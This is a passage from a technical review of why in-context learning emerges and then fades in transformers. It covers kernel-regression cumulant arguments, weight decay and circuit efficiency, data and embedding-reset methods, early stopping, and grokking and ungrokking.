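These explanations all involve two alternative solutions. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) argues that linear regression involves only one, because the early general solution is approximately a simplified version of the memorizing solution. The network reaches this simplified version before it learns the rest of the memorizing solution.

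A small case makes the argument concrete. Suppose y = βx plus noise with variance 1, every x is either 1 or −1, and the context has ten examples. Training uses only two tasks, β = 1 and β = −1. Let s be the sum of x times y over the ten examples. The best estimate of β for these two tasks is

tanh(s)

which is an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 1 and −1. If β could instead be any number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the best estimate would be

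s / 11

The best straight-line approximation to the S-shaped curve on the training data is also s/11, because its slope depends only on the mean and variance of the tasks, which are the same in both cases. For a new task with β = 0.5, s averages 5. There the line gives 0.45, close to the true 0.5, and the full curve gives 0.9999. A model that learns the line before the curve's bends will therefore generalize first and then memorize, even though training pushes it towards the full curve throughout.

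Turnbull and Simon show the general pattern in kernel regression, which combines fixed features without learning new ones. As the amount of training data increases, it learns polynomial terms of higher degree. The degree-one term uses only the average training task. The main degree-three term combines the examples in much the same way as ridge regression. Terms of higher degree pull the estimate towards the nearest training task.

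The reason is that the coefficient of each term depends on the task list's cumulants, a series of quantities that starts with the mean and covariance and continues with measures related to skewness and kurtosis (how heavy the tails are). A normal distribution has only the first two, so the best solution for new tasks has little beyond degree three. A finite list drawn from that distribution has higher cumulants by chance, and the terms that depend on them are useful only for memorizing the list. The match with ridge regression is approximate. With L examples and d dimensions, the degree-three part recovers about L/(L + d + 1) of the true task, or 64% for 16 examples in eight dimensions.

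Turnbull and Simon tested this theory's prediction about transformers, which do learn new features. They trained 12-layer transformers on lists of 256 tasks with the same mean and covariance but different kurtosis. All of the networks first approached ridge regression, and the one trained on an ordinary random list then began to memorize. Reducing the fourth cumulant to 0.3 times its usual size delayed memorization, and removing it kept the network generalizing until training ended. The number of tasks was the same in every case, so it cannot explain the difference.

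If the argument is right, the network loses its good performance on new tasks but keeps the part that produced it, which later terms override. The BERT heads that Bhaskar and colleagues studied had a similar history. The early part would belong to the finished memorizing solution, rather than being a scaffold for it or a competitor to it. Suppressing the early part throughout training should therefore leave the memorizing solution permanently incomplete. In the kernel theory, each term is learned at its own rate, so the higher-degree terms should still appear at about the usual time.

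This may also help explain the reverse order on sine waves. Kernel regression first uses the average training task, which is stored information, and then starts to use the examples. A network that relies on an average wave before it fits the one in the prompt may be going through the same first two stages. Turnbull and Simon tested only linear regression, though, so this is a conjecture.

### Observations on which the accounts disagree

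Suppressing the general solution in the regression task would distinguish between several of these explanations. If the two solutions compete, or if training trades loss against complexity, memorization should appear earlier. If the general solution is a scaffold, memorization should appear later. If it is an unfinished memorizing solution, the higher-degree terms should appear at the usual time but the final predictions should be worse. None of the regression studies included this experiment. The only direct test, blocking ICL on the character task, supported neither the scaffold explanation nor strong competition.

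The accounts also differ about what the early strategy depends on. Only the account that combines help with competition implies that ICL should form late when CIWL can't develop. The others don't imply a delay, so the slow learning of ICL on randomly relabelled characters is the main evidence for shared parts. The toy model shows that sharing parts isn't enough by itself, and that the slower mechanism must also make a large contribution.

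Studies also disagree about what happens when networks train on very many tasks. Raventós and colleagues claimed that with enough tasks, transformers only move closer to the general solution as training continues, and Carroll and colleagues' networks likewise stayed near ridge regression. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* instead reports a slow drift towards memorization, as its formula predicts. Longer runs could show whether the general solution lasts or fades too slowly to notice. The learning-rate schedule could matter too. In the urn task, gradually lowering the learning rate made networks follow the predicted path to memorization more closely, but this effect seemed to wear off later in training, and memorization then advanced more slowly than predicted.

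The kurtosis experiment is a problem for explanations based on complexity. A list of 256 tasks takes about the same space to store whatever its kurtosis, and Turnbull and Simon found that the best memorizing predictors differed only slightly in loss across their lists. If those explanations were right, memorization should have begun at similar times for all the lists. A measure of complexity based on the network's weights, such as the local learning coefficient, might distinguish the lists, but the experiment did not include one.

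Finally, researchers could check what remains inside the network after the early behaviour has gone. In the two-layer character network, the first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous token, so at least part of the ICL mechanism disappeared. For regression, the truncation argument implies that the general solution is still present, so removing the higher-degree terms from a network that has already memorized its tasks should restore good predictions on new ones. If training has instead replaced the general solution with a different algorithm, removing those terms would not bring it back.

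## Regularization and data that keep or remove an early structure

Researchers may want an early structure to last, to disappear, or to stay only until a later mechanism forms. A penalty on one structure, like the one on class-selective neurons, works only if researchers know what to measure. Weight decay and changes to the training data don't require that knowledge, but they affect every structure in the network. Whether a particular structure survives them depends on how large its weights have to be and how much it helps the network on the training data.

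### How weight decay chooses between circuits

Two circuits in a network may give the same answers on all the training data but need weights of different sizes to do so. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, call the circuit that needs smaller weights for the same output the more efficient one. They measure size by the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and add this penalty to the loss:

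α × ½ × norm²

Suppose one circuit needs a norm of 10 and the other a norm of 20, and their prediction errors are identical. Their penalties are 50α and 200α, which add 0.05 and 0.20 to the loss if α is 0.001. Replacing the second circuit with the first therefore lowers the total loss by 0.15. The network's answers on the training data stay the same, but its answers on other inputs may change completely.

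The less efficient circuit doesn't always disappear. If a circuit's output is proportional to its weights, the penalty is lowest when the efficient circuit supplies 80% of the output and the less efficient one supplies 20%. Their norms are then 8 and 4, and the penalty is ½(64 + 16)α, or 40α, compared with 50α for the efficient circuit alone. In a two-layer circuit, output grows with the square of the weights, so supplying 20% of the output still takes about 45% of the full norm. The same split would then have a penalty of 80α, and the penalty is lowest when the efficient circuit supplies all the output. Varma and colleagues prove for a simplified model that either result is possible, depending on how output scales with the weights.

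This calculation doesn't depend on when a circuit formed. Weight decay should keep an early structure that needs a smaller weight norm than its replacement and remove one that needs a larger norm. In-context learning in small transformers seems to be an example of the first case, and memorization in networks that learn arithmetic is an example of the second.

### Keeping in-context learning with weight decay

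In their 2023 study, Singh and colleagues added a penalty on the squared weights to the loss of the 12-layer network in which in-context learning (ICL) had faded. ICL declined more slowly as they strengthened the penalty. With the strongest penalties, it did not decline before training ended, and in-weights learning (IWL) rose and faded instead. They infer that the ICL circuit has a smaller norm than the IWL circuit.

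At penalty strengths above 0.0001, ICL faded again, and accuracy on the IWL test never rose above zero, so IWL can't have displaced ICL in those runs. More likely, the penalty was too strong for the network to maintain either strategy.

Singh and colleagues used only two random seeds per condition and trained for at most 50 million steps, so they say only that L2 regularization may eliminate the decline. Their IWL test is also limited, because CIWL needs the correct label in the context and the test leaves it out. A network with CIWL could still fail the test, so the result doesn't show how much of the competing strategy weight decay removed.

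Applying weight decay to only part of the network suggested where the competing strategy was stored. When Singh and colleagues penalized only the attention layers, ICL still faded. When they penalized only the feed-forward blocks or only the image encoder, it lasted better. They cite other research that locates stored associations in feed-forward blocks, and conclude that ICL lasts when weight decay penalizes the weights that store them. A practitioner may therefore do better to penalize the parts that the unwanted strategy uses than the whole network. This requires the two strategies to use different parts, but in the two-layer network CIWL had to rely on the attention heads that ICL also used, because there were no feed-forward blocks and the image encoder was fixed.

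With larger embeddings, ICL also peaked higher and declined more gradually. Singh and colleagues then trained networks on tasks that only one strategy could solve, and found that larger embeddings consistently helped IWL but not ICL. If larger embeddings only improved each strategy separately, they should have favoured IWL. Singh and colleagues therefore think that larger embeddings preserve ICL by reducing the two strategies' competition for space.

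Varma and colleagues suggest that circuit efficiency explains the L2 result, because ICL works for any character while memorization needs more weights for each additional one. If so, weight decay should protect ICL more as the number of characters grows. Singh and colleagues varied both weight decay and the number of characters but do not report varying them together.

### Data that keep in-context learning

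The data can favour ICL by making memorization harder or by making the answer easier to find in the context. The table summarizes the changes that Singh and colleagues tried in their two studies. They do not report using weight decay in either study.

| Change to the data | Peak of ICL | Decline after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 20 drawings per character instead of 10 | Higher | Steeper |
| 160 drawings per character instead of 20 | Lower | Steeper |
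| 12,800 characters instead of 1,600 | Higher | More gradual |
| Moderately uneven character frequencies | Much later | More gradual |
| Extremely uneven character frequencies | No ICL | – |
| Query identical to a drawing in the context | High and lasting | None seen |

Adding characters helped ICL more than adding drawings of each character. Singh and colleagues compared a dataset of 12,800 characters, each drawn 20 times, to one of 1,600 characters, each drawn 160 times. Both contain 256,000 drawings. With more characters, ICL peaked higher and declined more gradually, but it still faded eventually. Singh and colleagues attribute the improvement, tentatively, to how often each character appears. With 12,800 characters, each one is the query one-eighth as often as with 1,600, so the network has fewer opportunities to memorize its label.

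Uneven frequencies make some characters rare without adding new ones. Singh and colleagues used a Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the character at rank r is proportional to

1 / r^s

When the exponent s is 0, all characters are equally common, so any ten out of 1,600 make up 0.6% of the draws. The ten most common make up 37% of the draws when s is 1 and 94% when s is 2.

A Zipf exponent of 1 greatly delayed the peak of ICL and made the later decline more gradual. The rarest of 1,600 characters appears about once in 12,700 draws, so memorizing every label takes a long time. With an exponent of 2, which skews the data much more, ICL never appeared. A network that memorizes ten labels can answer most queries, so there is little training pressure to learn anything else. Singh and colleagues note that natural language has many rare words and a Zipf-like distribution, which might explain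 why nobody had yet documented this decline in large language models.

Changing the correct answers during training also makes memorization less useful. Ku and colleagues did this in their character task by giving each label some chance of switching at every step. When the correlation between a character's labels at successive steps was below 0.95, the network's final strategy depended mainly on how often the labels in the prompt were correct. At 0.95, a label lasts 40 steps on average, and a given character is the query only about three times in that period. Above 0.95, the network's preference for ICL fell sharply as the labels became more stable, unless the labels in the prompt were always correct.

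These methods all make memorization harder or less useful. In 2025, Singh and colleagues instead made matching easier by using an exact copy of the query as the relevant drawing in the context. Each character still had 20 drawings and a fixed label, so memorizing was as useful as before. ICL persisted in the two-layer network, and the network's score on the Flip evaluator approached 1. This evaluator measures whether the network follows the context or its memory.

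The evidence from the 12-layer network is weaker. When all three relevant drawings in the context matched the query, the Flip score showed no sign of declining. But ICL fades much more slowly in this network, and it had not faded completely by the end of even the comparison run without exact matches, so a longer run with exact matches could still show a decline.

Exact copies might also preserve a narrower ability than the practitioner wants. If the context always includes the query image itself, the network only needs to recognize identical images. Testing it on different drawings of the same character would help show whether the more general form of ICL had survived.

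### Resetting the embeddings

Anand and colleagues adapted a method called active forgetting to preserve structural ICL, which works even on tokens whose embeddings hold no information. Other researchers had developed the method to help language models learn new languages. Every k steps, it replaces all the token embeddings with random ones but leaves the rest of the network unchanged. These resets erase the information stored in the embeddings, so the network has to rely on context. They also keep exposing the network to random embeddings during training.

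In their main artificial task, a small BERT-style network had to tell whether a word was a noun or an adjective, using either the sentence pattern or memory. Of the 10,000 words, 10% could be either, so memory alone could reach at most 95% accuracy. Without any ambiguous words, no in-context strategy emerged. Structural ICL faded in ordinary training here too, but with resets every 1,000 steps, accuracy on random embeddings became nearly perfect, however uneven the word frequencies were.

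If the resets continue throughout training, the network can't keep anything in its embeddings. Anand and colleagues solve this with temporary forgetting, which resets the embeddings for the first N steps and then lets them train normally. After the resets stopped, the network could still handle new tokens, and it also memorized the common words. It relied more on context for words it knew when N was larger, and structural ICL survived only in some cases when N was small.

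The resets suppress memorization early in training and then stop, much like one arm of a suppression experiment, and their benefit to structural ICL remains afterward. But Anand and colleagues searched for the best k and N on each distribution, and the best values for a large model could be quite different. They leave large-scale pretraining to future work.

L2 regularization did not have the same effect. When Anand and colleagues compared the two methods on data with a Zipf exponent of 1.5, the network trained with L2 still did badly on rare and random tokens. The 2023 result concerned ordinary ICL with familiar inputs, so this finding doesn't contradict it. Weight decay penalizes storing information in the weights, but it doesn't train the network on embeddings that contain no stored information.

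Structural ICL can also be restored after it has faded. Anand and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 large for 2,000 steps, replacing about 10% of the tokens in each batch with random embeddings. They restored the original embeddings after every step so that the model didn't lose what it had stored there. The model became much more accurate on logical arguments containing an unknown token, while its accuracy stayed low after ordinary fine-tuning. So little training would more easily reconnect an existing mechanism to unfamiliar inputs than build a new one, so the result fits the idea that the model still had its in-context mechanism but could no longer apply it to random embeddings. However, the experiment didn't examine the mechanism directly.

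### Early stopping

The simplest way to keep an early structure is to stop training before it fades. In 2023, Singh and colleagues considered early stopping the only effective way to get both in-context learning (ICL) and in-weights learning (IWL), because L2 regularization preserved ICL but left little or no IWL. Early stopping was more useful when the data was moderately uneven, because the network had memorized some labels by the time ICL was strong. Temporary forgetting is now an alternative, at least in small networks.

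It is hard to know when to stop because the training loss does not signal the change. A developer has to run a separate test throughout training, preferably one that reveals the change early, like the Flip evaluator. In the large language models that *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* followed, the balance between context and memory fluctuated, so stopping at the first decline could be too soon.

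Early stopping gives up whatever the network would have learned later. Weight decay and changes to the data let training continue but alter what the network learns. If only in-context learning (ICL) matters, weight decay or exact matches may be enough. A developer who also wants the network to memorize common facts has more reason to stop early or use temporary resets.

### Removing a memorizing circuit

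Stopping training early would be a mistake when the early structure is the unwanted one. In grokking, for example, a network first memorizes its training examples and generalizes to new ones only long after its training accuracy has reached 100%. Singh and colleagues describe the fading of ICL as the opposite of grokking, because the network moves from a general solution to a less general one.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied this in a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, where counting restarts at 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it generalized after about 10,000 epochs.

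By then the network had learned to add numbers as rotations. It represents each number as an angle, adds the angles and finds the answer that matches the total. It does this at five frequencies, which differ in how far the angle moves when a number increases by one. Nanda and colleagues used these frequencies to track the two solutions separately. At each checkpoint, they measured the training loss after removing the five frequencies from the output, to see how well memorization works alone. They also measured the loss after keeping only those frequencies, to see how well the general circuit works alone.

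| Phase | Epochs | Loss without the five frequencies | Loss with only the five frequencies | Ordinary test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Continues to fall | Drops suddenly |

The general circuit therefore formed well before the network's behaviour changed. During the second phase, the memorizing solution still interfered with answers on new pairs. Test performance improved suddenly only in the third phase, as weight decay removed the memorizing solution. Stopping training at epoch 8,000 would have left a network that failed on new sums even though it already contained most of a circuit that could solve them.

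The sum of the squared weights fell gradually during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, as expected if weight decay was driving both. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports the same three phases on related mathematical tasks, with the sum of the squared weights peaking at the end of memorization. Stronger evidence comes from varying weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks took much longer to generalize with less weight decay, and never generalized without weight decay or some other regularization. In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024), a low weight decay of 0.1 also delayed generalization.

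These strengths are not comparable with Singh and colleagues' limit of 0.0001. Nanda and colleagues used a strength of 1 with AdamW, which shrinks the weights directly at each step. Singh and colleagues added the penalty to the loss, and their optimizer, Adam, rescaled its effect for each weight.

Cleanup may also leave traces of memorization in the network's output. At the end of training, keeping only the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful.

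### How the amount of data decides which circuit wins

Weight decay removes memorization only if the general circuit has a smaller weight penalty, which depends on the amount of training data. A memorizing circuit needs larger weights as the training set grows because it has to store each new example, while the general circuit works for any pair of numbers and doesn't. In the earlier example, memorizing might take a norm of 20 for a large training set but only 5 for a small one. With the small set, the penalty would be 12.5α for memorizing and 50α for the general circuit, so weight decay would favour memorization.

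To check this, Varma and colleagues studied each solution separately. They trained some networks on random labels, which forced them to memorize, and others on large datasets, which led them to rely almost entirely on the rotation method. At the same output strength, the norm of the memorizing networks grew with dataset size, while the norm of the networks using the rotation method did not. The results varied considerably between random seeds.

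There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the memorizing and generalizing circuits are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already generalized would return to memorization if they continued training it on a small enough subset of its data. Their experiments confirmed this effect, which they call ungrokking. Test accuracy fell from near 100% to near zero when the subset was below a certain size. This threshold was almost the same for every strength of weight decay they tried, and ungrokking also appeared on other tasks.

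In these experiments, the data determined which circuit the network ended up using, and the strength of weight decay mainly affected how long the change took. An early structure may also return after it is removed, since further training on a small dataset can bring memorization back, even if all its examples come from the original data.

Near the critical dataset size, both circuits can remain. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on slightly larger datasets, and at least six ended with middling test accuracy long after they had fitted the training data. Others stayed at that level for millions of epochs before generalizing fully, so a structure that appears to have partly survived may still be fading.

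Efficiency doesn't fully explain grokking, because other researchers have observed it without weight decay, though it is then slower and harder to produce. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself also tends toward efficient circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work in which researchers could produce or eliminate grokking by controlling the size of the initial weights. Large initial weights let a network memorize quickly, and weight decay then takes time to shrink them to a size at which the network generalizes.

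### Whether memorization helps the general circuit to form

Grokking is usually explained as competition between a memorizing circuit and a general one, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents it that way. It also looks like scaffolding, because the general circuit forms while the memorizing one is in place, and the memorizing one then disappears. None of these studies prevented memorization to see whether the general circuit would form earlier or later without it.

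A network doesn't always need to memorize before it generalizes. When Nanda and colleagues provided enough data, training and test loss fell together, with no period in which the network had only memorized. But memorization might still speed up generalization when data are scarce, for example by building representations of the numbers that the general circuit can use. It might also slow generalization, since a network that already fits its training data has little prediction error left to learn from.

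Varma and colleagues reproduced grokking in a simulation where memorization could not have helped the general solution form. The memorizing and general solutions were both fixed tables of answers, and training changed only how strongly each one contributed to the output. Grokking appeared when the general table needed smaller weights to produce the same output but was slower to strengthen. When the two tables strengthened equally fast, test loss fell from the start. Competition alone can therefore produce the grokking curve, but the simulation can't show how a real general circuit forms because the tables were ready-made.

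Suppressing memorization in a real network would be difficult because it isn't confined to a few heads or neurons. From the first training step, researchers could restrict the output to the five frequencies, but this would also supply part of the general solution. If the network then generalized sooner, they couldn't tell whether removing memorization or supplying the frequencies had helped.

### When weight decay has to act

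If an early structure is a scaffold, it needs to remain until the later mechanism can work without it. When researchers add the aid themselves, they can wait until the network succeeds and then withdraw the aid gradually, as Aquino-Michaels did. Weight decay may sometimes achieve similar timing without a schedule. In grokking, removing the memorizing circuit before the general one could replace it would greatly increase the training loss, so moderate weight decay removes it only as the general circuit takes over. Stronger weight decay might outweigh the increase in loss and remove the memorizing circuit too soon.

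It is less clear when weight decay has to be active. Ranadive and colleagues cite work in which late regularization made little difference, which suggests that switching on weight decay later might not remove a scaffold. Grokking suggests that it could, since the memorizing circuit disappears thousands of epochs after the network has fitted its training data. Singh and colleagues also cite a language-model study in which the benefit of training with weight decay appeared only late, and they speculate that weight decay may have been preventing ICL from fading.

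These observations may not conflict. If a network has settled on one solution early, there may be no alternative with smaller weights for later weight decay to favour, whereas in grokking a second solution is still developing. But Nanda and colleagues used weight decay from the start, which could have influenced which circuits formed, so the late cleanup doesn't prove that weight decay applied only late would have been enough.

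The character task would suit this test because ICL has a clear peak and L2 regularization is known to preserve it. One network could have weight decay only until the peak, and another only from the peak onward. ICL should persist only in the second network if weight decay works by penalizing ICL less than its competitor, and only in the first if it works by influencing early learning. ICL might also fade in both, which would mean the penalty must act throughout training.
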